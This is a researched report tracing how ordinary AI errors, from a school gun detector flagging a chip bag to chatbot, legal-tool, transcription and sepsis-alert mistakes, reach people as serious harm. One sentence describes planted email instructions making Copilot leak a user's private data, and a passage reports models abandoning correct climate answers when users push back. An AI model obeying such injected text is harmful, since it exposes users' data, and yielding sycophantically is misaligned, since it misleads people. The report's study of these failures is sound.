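# Which everyday AI errors caused the first serious harms

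## What counts as an everyday error, a serious harm and a first case

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, match faces, check benefit claims, steer cars and watch security cameras, and they sometimes make mistakes. Most of these mistakes waste a few minutes of someone's time. Some have led to deaths, wrongful arrests, unlawful debts and lost court cases, although nobody intended harm and the mistake was often mundane. Finding out which kinds of mistake first caused serious harm requires tracing each one from the system's output to the person it hurt. A false alarm at an American school in 2025 is a convenient starting point because it is better documented than most.

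### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school's security cameras feed video to Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that looks for objects resembling firearms. The software flagged Allen. About twenty minutes later, police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found a chip bag.

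Accounts of what set the software off differ a little. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, in an early account of the evening by the local news outlet The Baltimore Banner. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated and put the weight on his hand. Its investigators described an item that stuck out slightly past the fingers, at a slight angle, near hip or pocket level, and they concluded that the software had not reacted to the bag alone, as The Baltimore Banner reported that November. The students who later sued say that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

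Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school system within seconds. It is hard to judge from outside whether that was reasonable, because Omnilert cited its privacy policy and did not release the picture. Its spokesperson maintained that the object still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the picture that evening, said it looked like a bag of chips. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes how several of the officers came to agree with him when they looked at the picture together after the search.

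Next came three people with the authority to decide: the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and the police department's own school-safety liaison. They got it right almost at once. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: the three reviewers look at it and cancel it.
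- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer who works with the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
- 7:23: the first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

So a police representative had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first police officer turned up to act on it.

Under the school system's procedure, only its safety department calls the police about an alert. Principals receive alerts and cancellations to keep them informed. But the Kenwood alert went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and nothing in the software stopped a recipient from calling the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in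 on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The responding officers had not seen it either, according to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026).

Some of this is in dispute. Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to their lawyers' account on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the principal sent a screenshot to the resource officer without checking whether the alert was still live, and police handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. One of the lawyers has called the principal's report an override of the cancellation. School officials had said that she did not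 know about the cancellation. No court has ruled on any of it. Press summaries, which are the source of much of what people know about AI failures, also vary. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the school system's timeline.

### The harm pathway

A *harm pathway* is the chain of steps from a wrong output to the injury or loss. At Kenwood, the software misread a hand, a company reviewer agreed with it, a correct cancellation went out but a principal did not see it, a school officer relayed the alert, and armed police acted on it. If the chain had been broken at any point, Allen's evening would have been undisturbed.

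Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the case as a worked example in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Their judgment that the model error was ordinary and that the severity came from the escalation procedure around it seems right. They also list the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing failure, which seems wrong, or at least too simple. Humans looked twice before anyone called the police, and the second time they correctly issued a cancellation. The principal did not read it, and another reviewer's cancellation would have gone unread too.

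Changing who receives the alerts looks more promising. Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. This is his account of his own programme, which is much smaller than Baltimore County's. Still, sending alerts only to the security team would have removed the step that failed at Kenwood.

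Accident investigators have long thought in chains like this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts their methods to AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. It divides causes into the system's design, the conditions of its use, and the agent's own errors of observation or decision. Gun Detect is not such an agent, but the division fits well enough. The low threshold for raising an alert was part of the design, the lighting and small phone screen were conditions of use, and the misread hand was the error itself. Each of these is a *failure mode*, a specific way in which a system, its users or its surroundings go wrong, and a different party was responsible for each and could have fixed it.

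### Everyday error, misuse, attack

An *everyday error* is a wrong output from a system that someone is using for its evident purpose, with no attacker and no user who intends harm. For example, the school was using a gun detector to detect guns, and no one was trying to fool it.

The definition excludes three causes of harm that often appear in the same lists. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for a Georgetown University policy centre, distinguishes them among six mechanisms of AI harm, half of them intentional. *Harm by design* comes from a system built to do harm, such as an app that generates fake nude images of real people. *Misuse* is using a system against its developer's intentions, as when users of the forum 4chan made hateful impersonations of celebrities with a commercial voice generator. In an *attack*, an outsider interferes with a system to make it misbehave.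 Ezell and colleagues describe security testers who planted instructions in an email that made Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, reveal a user's private information.

An attack can make an AI system's output as wrong as labelling a chip bag as a gun. Attacks and everyday errors should still be kept separate because they call for different remedies, since better security would not have helped Allen, whose chip bag was mislabelled without any attack.

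Hoffmann concedes that intentional and unintentional harms can't be cleanly separated. Negligence and reckless disregard fall between unforeseeable accidents and deliberate injury, and outsiders can rarely see enough of an organisation's decisions to tell which of these occurred. Hoffmann treats unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, and the same rule is sensible for everyday errors. If a court finds that Omnilert or the school system was negligent, the Kenwood alert will still count as an everyday error, though one that somebody should have planned for. A case in which an agency knows that most of its system's outputs are wrong and enforces them anyway is close to the edge of the definition.

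Omnilert and the school system raise a more basic objection, that there was no error. The superintendent said the program did what it was supposed to do, which was to send a signal for humans to check. In a November 2026 statement carried by WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert said it was sorry for what the students went through, and that it builds the system to forward anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". On this view, the output was only a signal to look, and sending it was reasonable.

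This argument has some merit. For a detector of fixed quality, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, so a detector that never raised a false alarm would probably miss real guns. Omnilert faces a separate lawsuit alleging that its software missed a gun before a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025, though nobody has proved that in court. But if an output counted as correct whenever it matched the design, a detector designed to flag every pupil who walked past would never make a mistake. It is more sensible to judge an output by what was actually there. The alert was wrong because there was no gun, and if the software did overlook the gun in Nashville, that was an everyday error too.

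### Incidents, hazards and serious harm

The most widely used official vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Ezell and colleagues reproduce its definitions. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

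- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not yet done so.

At 7:06 p.m. the Kenwood alert was a hazard at most. By about 7:23 it had become an incident, although the software had done nothing more. A few weeks later another Omnilert alert sent police to search Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff or officers moved students elsewhere, the search turned up no weapon, and school activities resumed, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. That looks more like a hazard, although any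 fear it caused students could reasonably count as harm.

The OECD definition doesn't require an error. The "use" of an AI system can qualify on its own, so a deepfake that works perfectly is an incident if it hurts someone. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm, so a small copyright breach counts as well as a death. Severity is how bad a harm is for the people it affects, regardless of how often it happens, and researchers use different scales to measure it. A workable threshold for *serious harm* includes death, significant physical or mental injury, arrest or detention, the unlawful loss of money that a person lives on, and the loss of a legal case or a comparable right.

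Kenwood only narrowly meets that threshold. Jiao and colleagues coded it as a loss of rights and freedoms, since nobody was physically injured. Allen's grandfather said a month later that Allen was in therapy, and the students' lawyer has described flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety. The harm could have been much worse. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

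Several of the best-known cases of harm by computer involve *rule-based automation*, in which a machine applies fixed rules that people wrote. The standard example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, played no part in the disputed calculations in these cases. AI incident studies often include them anyway. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit public collection on which Hoffmann draws, covers "algorithmic systems and AI" together. There is a decent argument for this, because a person with an unlawful debt has the same problem whichever kind of program calculated it, and because Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities. This report labels these cases "rule-based" throughout so that readers who want to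 know what machine learning has done can exclude them.

### How many uses it takes to make a harm

The pathway can be written as a product:

serious harms = uses × share wrong × share acted on uncorrected × share with serious consequences

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous step. The third factor, for instance, is the share of wrong outputs that somebody acts on before anyone corrects them. Two hypothetical systems, with made-up numbers, show how much the later factors can matter.

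| Step | Invented chatbot | Invented benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000,000 answers | 100,000 decisions |
| Wrong | 2%, or 2,000,000 | 20%, or 20,000 |
| Acted on uncorrected | 10%, or 200,000 | 90%, or 18,000 |
| Serious consequences | 1 in 10,000, or 20 | 5%, or 900 |

The chatbot produces a hundred times as many wrong outputs as the benefits system but causes about one forty-fifth as much serious harm. It causes one serious harm in every 5 million answers, while the benefits system causes nearly one in every hundred decisions. Someone who compared only the number of errors would wrongly conclude that the chatbot is more dangerous. Error rates alone give the right ranking here, but they make the benefits system look ten times as dangerous per use, when it is 45,000 times as dangerous.

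Because the factors are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the harm, so it makes sense for an engineer to work on whichever is easiest to halve. For Omnilert, that may not be the share of alerts that are wrong, because a stricter detector might miss real guns.

The shares are hard to fill in for real systems because their product is exact only if they all describe the same system and the same users. In practice, one study measures how often a system is wrong on test questions and another measures how often volunteers catch mistakes in a laboratory. Multiplying the two results gives at best a rough estimate for any actual group of clients.

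Even for Baltimore County, where an inspector general had access to the records, the available figures give only part of the product. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call. In their lawsuit, the students use the second figure to claim that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

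Guns are rare in schools, so software that watches thousands of cameras for them will raise mostly false alarms even if it seldom errs on a single image. The number is therefore not damning, but it does mean that a high confidence score on one alert is a poor guide to whether police should come. It also means that safety depended on the third factor. Staff received thousands of alerts, and two false ones are known to have brought police, at Kenwood and Parkville, though there may be others that never reached the news. The third factor was therefore probably tiny, but with that many alerts, some false ones still brought police.

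### What keeps an error from being corrected

Three ideas help to explain why the third factor is high in some settings and low in others.

*Over-reliance* is acting on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Sending armed officers on the strength of a Gun Detect alert looks like over-reliance, since so few alerts justify any call to the police, but some of what went wrong was trust in a colleague. By the time the alert reached the first officer, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, without any of the doubt attached to the software's guess. However, the students say in their lawsuit that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, which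 would help officers know that the report could be wrong.

A system is *opaque* when the people who use it or are assessed by it cannot inspect the reasons for its output. Gun Detect is opaque, and the company and the inspector general explained the same alert differently. But its output came with a photograph, which three competent people could check in two minutes without knowing anything about the software. A risk score or a debt notice can't be checked this way. If a debt notice gives only a total, the recipient has to reconstruct the calculation to find the mistake.

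*Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an output and have it corrected. A right of appeal that takes two years and a lawyer provides little of it, because it will correct few errors. Allen had almost no chance to contest anything before the harm. An officer asked whether he had a gun, he said no, and a search confirmed it within minutes, but by then he had been on his knees in handcuffs. His formal challenge, the lawsuit, came nearly thirteen months later.

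The inspector general found that the software showed no bias. Investigators reasoned that it considers objects, not race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather did not accept the finding. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. An audit of the detector cannot answer that, because the principal's decision came later in the process.

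### Three meanings of "first"

The "first" serious harm from an AI error can mean the first that occurred, the first that someone publicly documented, or the first that a court or official inquiry attributed to the system. The dates can be years apart.

In the Kenwood case, the event, its documentation and its possible attribution to AI came unusually close together. The detention occurred on 20 October 2025, and the Baltimore Banner published a detailed account within days. The AI Incident Database's *Taki Allen* page lists it as incident 1250 and as an "alleged" false positive, which documents the event without attributing it to anything. In November 2025 the inspector general traced the police response to the way the alerts displayed cancellations and to weak school procedures. Whether this finding attributes the harm to the AI system depends on whether the notification screen is part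 of that system, and people could reasonably disagree about that. No court has yet addressed the question.

Nobody proposes Kenwood as a first in any of the three senses. Other kinds of error have much longer gaps between the dates, and the length varies from one kind to another. A judge who finds that a cited case does not exist can document the error and attribute it in a single order. A family that repays a debt it never owed may not learn for years that a computer had miscalculated, and reporters have nothing to write about until enough such families compare their experiences. Press coverage also favours striking events, as Hoffmann warns about the database, and a boy held at gunpoint over a bag of Doritos is more striking than a wrong figure in a letter. Most people who ask which errors did harm first want to know about first occurrence, but the evidence for that date is usually the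 worst. A ranking built from news reports or judgments may therefore put a fast and visible kind of error ahead of a slow one that had been hurting people for years.

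## Audits of how often deployed systems are wrong

The amount of serious harm depends on four factors multiplied together, and the share of wrong outputs is the easiest for an outsider to measure. A tester needs access to the system, a set of inputs and a rule for marking the outputs. Outsiders have audited AI assistants that answer news questions, legal research tools, speech transcription and a hospital sepsis alarm. The published error rates range from about 1 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, and much of that spread comes from what the testers chose to count.

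### News answers

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added slant and confusion of opinion with fact, without knowing which assistant had produced each answer.

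An inaccuracy counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". This is the closest the study comes to judging harm, and it covers only what a reader would come to believe. Across all the criteria, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81 per cent had at least one problem when minor ones are included.

The 45 per cent includes answers with problems other than false statements. Significant sourcing problems, such as a missing link or one that did not support the claim, contributed most, affecting 31 per cent of answers. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20 per cent. Excluding quotations, the figure is 17 per cent, calculated from the study's raw counts.

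| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts, leaving quotations aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but best on plain facts, although the gaps in the last column are small. The headline ranking would mislead someone choosing an assistant to settle a factual question.

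Many of the factual errors were outdated information. In late May 2025, three of the four assistants named Francis as the current pope, five weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. That mistake does readers little harm, but the EBU and BBC single out some errors about the law as potentially consequential. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law doesn't regulate it. Gemini said that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the ban covered only selling and supplying them. The marking scale has no grade above "significant", so an error about the pope can get the same mark as an error about the law.

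According to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026), the Polish readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026. When the EBU (2025) published the original results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The 45 per cent figure therefore describes assistants that are well over a year old.

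### Legal research tools

Companies that sell AI assistants for legal work have made strong promises about them. LexisNexis, for example, guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. Hallucination is the usual word for *fabrication*, false content that a model presents as fact. The sellers based these promises on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real documents and the model writes its answer from the results.

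Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested whether legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were free of hallucination. They preregistered the audit, committing to a plan before running it, so they could not pick whichever analysis made the products look worst. The tools each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison.

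Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a document, but the model can still misreport a real one. The EBU and BBC journalists found an example in a news answer from Gemini. It cited a White House page about American tariffs on Canada and Mexico, and wrote that the tariffs covered goods including "fentanyl-related items". According to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A user who saw the citation but did not open it would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

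Every hallucination has equal weight in the figure of 17 to 33 per cent, however much or little it could harm a client. Magesh and Surani present their results as evidence of how closely lawyers need to supervise and verify such tools, so the harm depends on whether the lawyer checks the output. Courts have since sanctioned lawyers who did not check. The audit dates from May 2024 and is too old to show how accurate today's products are, but it shows that a vendor's guarantee could be badly wrong and that buyers had no systematic outside test to check it against.

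### Transcripts of things nobody said

Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 audio clips through Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model, for a 2024 study summarised in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection centred on people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken.

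Koenecke and colleagues also sorted the invented text by content and found that 38 per cent of it was harmful in one of three ways: it perpetuated violence, invented associations or implied a false authority. That comes to roughly 50 clips, or one in 260. These labels are more specific than "could mislead", but they still depend only on the wording, so an invented violent sentence gets the same label in a podcast transcript as in a police interview transcript.

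*Calm-Whisper* (2025) states that reviewers can recognise and filter out most hallucinations in speech transcripts. This is plausible when a reviewer still has the recording, but it is less reassuring when transcripts are filed without review.

The average error rate also doesn't show how errors differ between speakers. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucination in recordings with long pauses, so people who speak haltingly probably get more of these errors than others.

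Researchers have since looked more closely at audio with no speech, where any transcribed text is an error. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model, wrote text for 40.3 per cent of such inputs, often a stock phrase from subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), reports a rate of 86.88 per cent for the same version on their own test audio, which they cut to 27.33 per cent by adjusting the model's internal signals. Four other speech models tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) also wrote text for between 25 and 36 per cent of files that contained only noise.

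These rates are much higher than the original 1 per cent, but the two aren't directly comparable. The higher rates measure how often the system invents text when given a stretch of non-speech, and most recordings that people want transcribed are mostly speech. A product that cuts out the silences first would avoid many of these errors.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic, a supplier of electronic medical records, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of it. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when Wong and colleagues published an independent check in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* restates their three main results:

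- The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.
- The sensitivity was 33 per cent, so the model missed two out of three patients who had sepsis.
- The positive predictive value was 12 per cent, so about seven alerts in eight were false.

The scoring rule separates two kinds of harm that a single error rate would not distinguish. A missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm takes staff attention away from other patients.

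Epic has replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers version 2 across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the earlier model's. But the positive predictive value was still low, the alert burden was high, and results varied a lot between institutions.

Like guns in schools, sepsis is uncommon enough that even a much better model can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 patients have it. A model that catches 80 per cent of them raises 240 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,700, it raises 970 false ones, and only one alert in five is right. (These numbers are invented.)

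Even the AUC depends on how testers calculate it. Outside validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. These values vary because both the hospitals and the testing methods differ. The model rescores each patient repeatedly, and a tester can judge it on each patient's highest score or on every score. The definition of sepsis and the time window before its onset also affect the results, as *Transforming sepsis management* explains. A hospital has to test the model on its own wards to know how well it will work there.

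### Factual errors in 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 prompted several new audits of chatbots, whose results seem to conflict. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that nearly 40 per cent of the election answers from eight models had at least one factual error. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit, put the figure at 5.1 per cent for seven chatbots. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares the two and notes that the news agency that reported Forum AI's figure gave neither the number of questions nor the scoring method.

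The 40 per cent figure is hard to use without those. An earlier Forum AI test shows how much the result can depend on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes the test, which put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to four chatbots. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 per cent failed when the researchers also assessed bias and the choice of sources.

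IFPG's results are more informative because they separate errors in general from errors that could mislead a voter. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports the results, which were collected in October using questions that voters really ask. On the practicalities of voting, 13.9 per cent of answers were outdated or inaccurate. IFPG judged that errors in 5.9 per cent of answers could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. IFPG's definition of potential harm is the most useful in any of these chatbot audits because it specifies how a user could be harmed.

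The results also varied widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth.

Accuracy seems to have improved over time, though nobody has run the same election test throughout. PBS reported that raters at a 2024 workshop judged more than half of the election answers from five models inaccurate and 40 per cent harmful. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

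An audit that asks each question only once can't easily detect inconsistent answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The models were usually right and resisted well-known falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But several answered a question about England's last major football trophy correctly on some days and wrongly on others, so a user who trusted a model after one correct answer could still be misled later. Some models gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

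Pressure from users can also make models less accurate. University College London researchers working for UNESCO found that models answered straightforward climate questions correctly about 90 per cent of the time. When testers repeatedly disputed correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or reassure them when it should correct them. Testers who ask each question once and never dispute the answer will miss it, and people who already believe something false are the most likely to argue.

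AI summaries at the top of search results may be less reliable than chatbots, at least on propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and the search summaries did worse. Deliberate disinformation is closer to an attack than to an everyday error, so the result is weak evidence of how often the summaries get ordinary questions wrong.

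### How well the developers' replies hold up

Developers usually respond to audits by saying that the questions were unrepresentative, the tested version was out of date, or the marking was too strict, and each of these objections is valid for some audits.

The error rate depends on which questions are asked. In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing ran from 9 per cent, for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, to 48 per cent, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The broadcasters took their questions from real audience searches, without considering difficulty. If anything, the study's design helped the assistants. The broadcasters had to fix the list well in advance, which left out many breaking stories, the kind that assistants handle worst, and they lifted the technical blocks that keep some assistants off their sites.

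Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people type that, and it may have caused some of the false attributions, but it hardly explains errors such as naming the wrong pope.

The case for Whisper is stronger, because the speech in AphasiaBank is very unlike ordinary dictation. But courts and clinics also have to transcribe people who have had a stroke.

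The complaint about versions was partly right when the EBU and BBC published. By 16 October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the free ChatGPT they tested, but the free Gemini still ran on the same model as in the test. The complaint now applies to all the older audits. Updates seem to help. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent about six months later, even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, but it was running GPT-4o both times. The samples were only 362 and 237 answers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The IFPG and Full Fact tests found that the chatbots available in autumn 2026 still gave outdated answers.

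Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised a subtler version of this objection with IFPG, noting that part of the testing went through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had internally compared tests run with and without the interface and found similar results. This comparison is weaker evidence than a published one, but it does address Anthropic's objection.

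The complaint that the marking was too strict is fair for the 81 per cent figure, which includes slips that would mislead nobody, but weaker for the 45 per cent figure. The broadcasters compete with the assistants for audiences and so have an interest in a high number. However, the marking was blind, and a second team checked the evidence for each significant problem. The complaint applies most strongly to a July 2026 test of money questions for Saturn, a company that builds tools for financial advisers. An answer passed only if it had every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would think essential. The models scored 43 per cent, according to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*. Many of the other answers may have been incomplete rather than false, though a missing warning can still cost someone money.

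### Why an error rate is not a harm rate

Even a perfect audit would only measure wrong outputs, because nobody acts on a test answer. Before one of IFPG's misleading answers could prevent someone from voting, a real voter would have to ask the question, believe the reply, not see the correct date anywhere else and then act too late, and the audit measures none of these steps.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Some of the EBU and BBC journalists needed several hours to check a single answer properly, longer than most users would spend. However, in a survey that Infobae cites, two in five Americans had looked for election information with AI tools, but only 40 per cent trusted the tools on when, where and how to vote. What people say about trust in a survey may differ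 from what they do with an answer, so researchers also run experiments on people using these systems.

Depending on where it is used, a system with a lower error rate can do more harm than one with a higher rate. Seven in eight alerts from the old sepsis model were false, but each went to a clinician who could examine the patient, and a missed case did no harm if a nurse had already spotted it. Whisper invented text in only one in a hundred clips, but an invented sentence could stay in an unreviewed transcript permanently.

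Audits are also poor evidence about which errors did harm first, because an error can occur long before anyone measures it. Hospitals commonly start using sepsis models without first testing them on their own patients. The first Epic model was already running in hundreds of hospitals when Wong and colleagues measured how many sepsis cases it missed, and it is not possible to tell from their figures which patient was the first to be treated late because of it.

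## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

Psychologists were studying how people supervise fallible machines decades before today's chatbots, starting with control rooms and cockpits. More recent experiments give doctors and ordinary users AI advice that is sometimes wrong, usually by design, and measure how much of the wrong advice they accept. People accept a lot of it, even when they have long experience or special training, but most of the experiments have features that make their exact figures hard to apply elsewhere.

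### How people miss a machine's mistakes

Engineers who automate an industrial process usually leave a person in charge of abnormal conditions. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can expand the problems with this human operator instead of eliminating them. One reason, from laboratory studies of vigilance, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A blog post about the paper, *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes her on this and raises it as a difficulty for anyone who expects a human driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. Operators who no longer do the work themselves also get less of the practice and feedback that would help them recognise trouble.

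People also make mistakes while they are paying attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, a person follows a wrong prompt, like a doctor who treats a patient for sepsis only because a false alarm went off. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, like a nurse who sees no sepsis alert and assumes the patient is fine. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, because a wrong prompt at least gives people something to check.

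*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

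*Anchoring* is a subtler problem. People who see a figure before making their own estimate tend to stay too close to it, even if they then weigh the evidence honestly. A radiologist who would have called an image harmless may settle on "probably harmless" after seeing a worrying score. The human listeners in Britain's English-test case, who reviewed recordings that voice-matching software had already flagged, may have been influenced in the same way.

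### Radiologists and wrong prompts

Medical images suit this kind of research because later tests or years of follow-up can show what was there. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the experimenters had simulated it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

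A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, looked for the same effect in brain scans. Nine readers each examined 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same brain scans, false AI prompt |
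|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. On the brain scans, it seems to have protected the senior readers completely, though each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. On the mammograms, even the most experienced group read fewer than half correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

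The mammogram figures compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, so part of the gap is the help that radiologists got from the right suggestions. It is unknown how many of the 12 misleading cases they would have got right by themselves.

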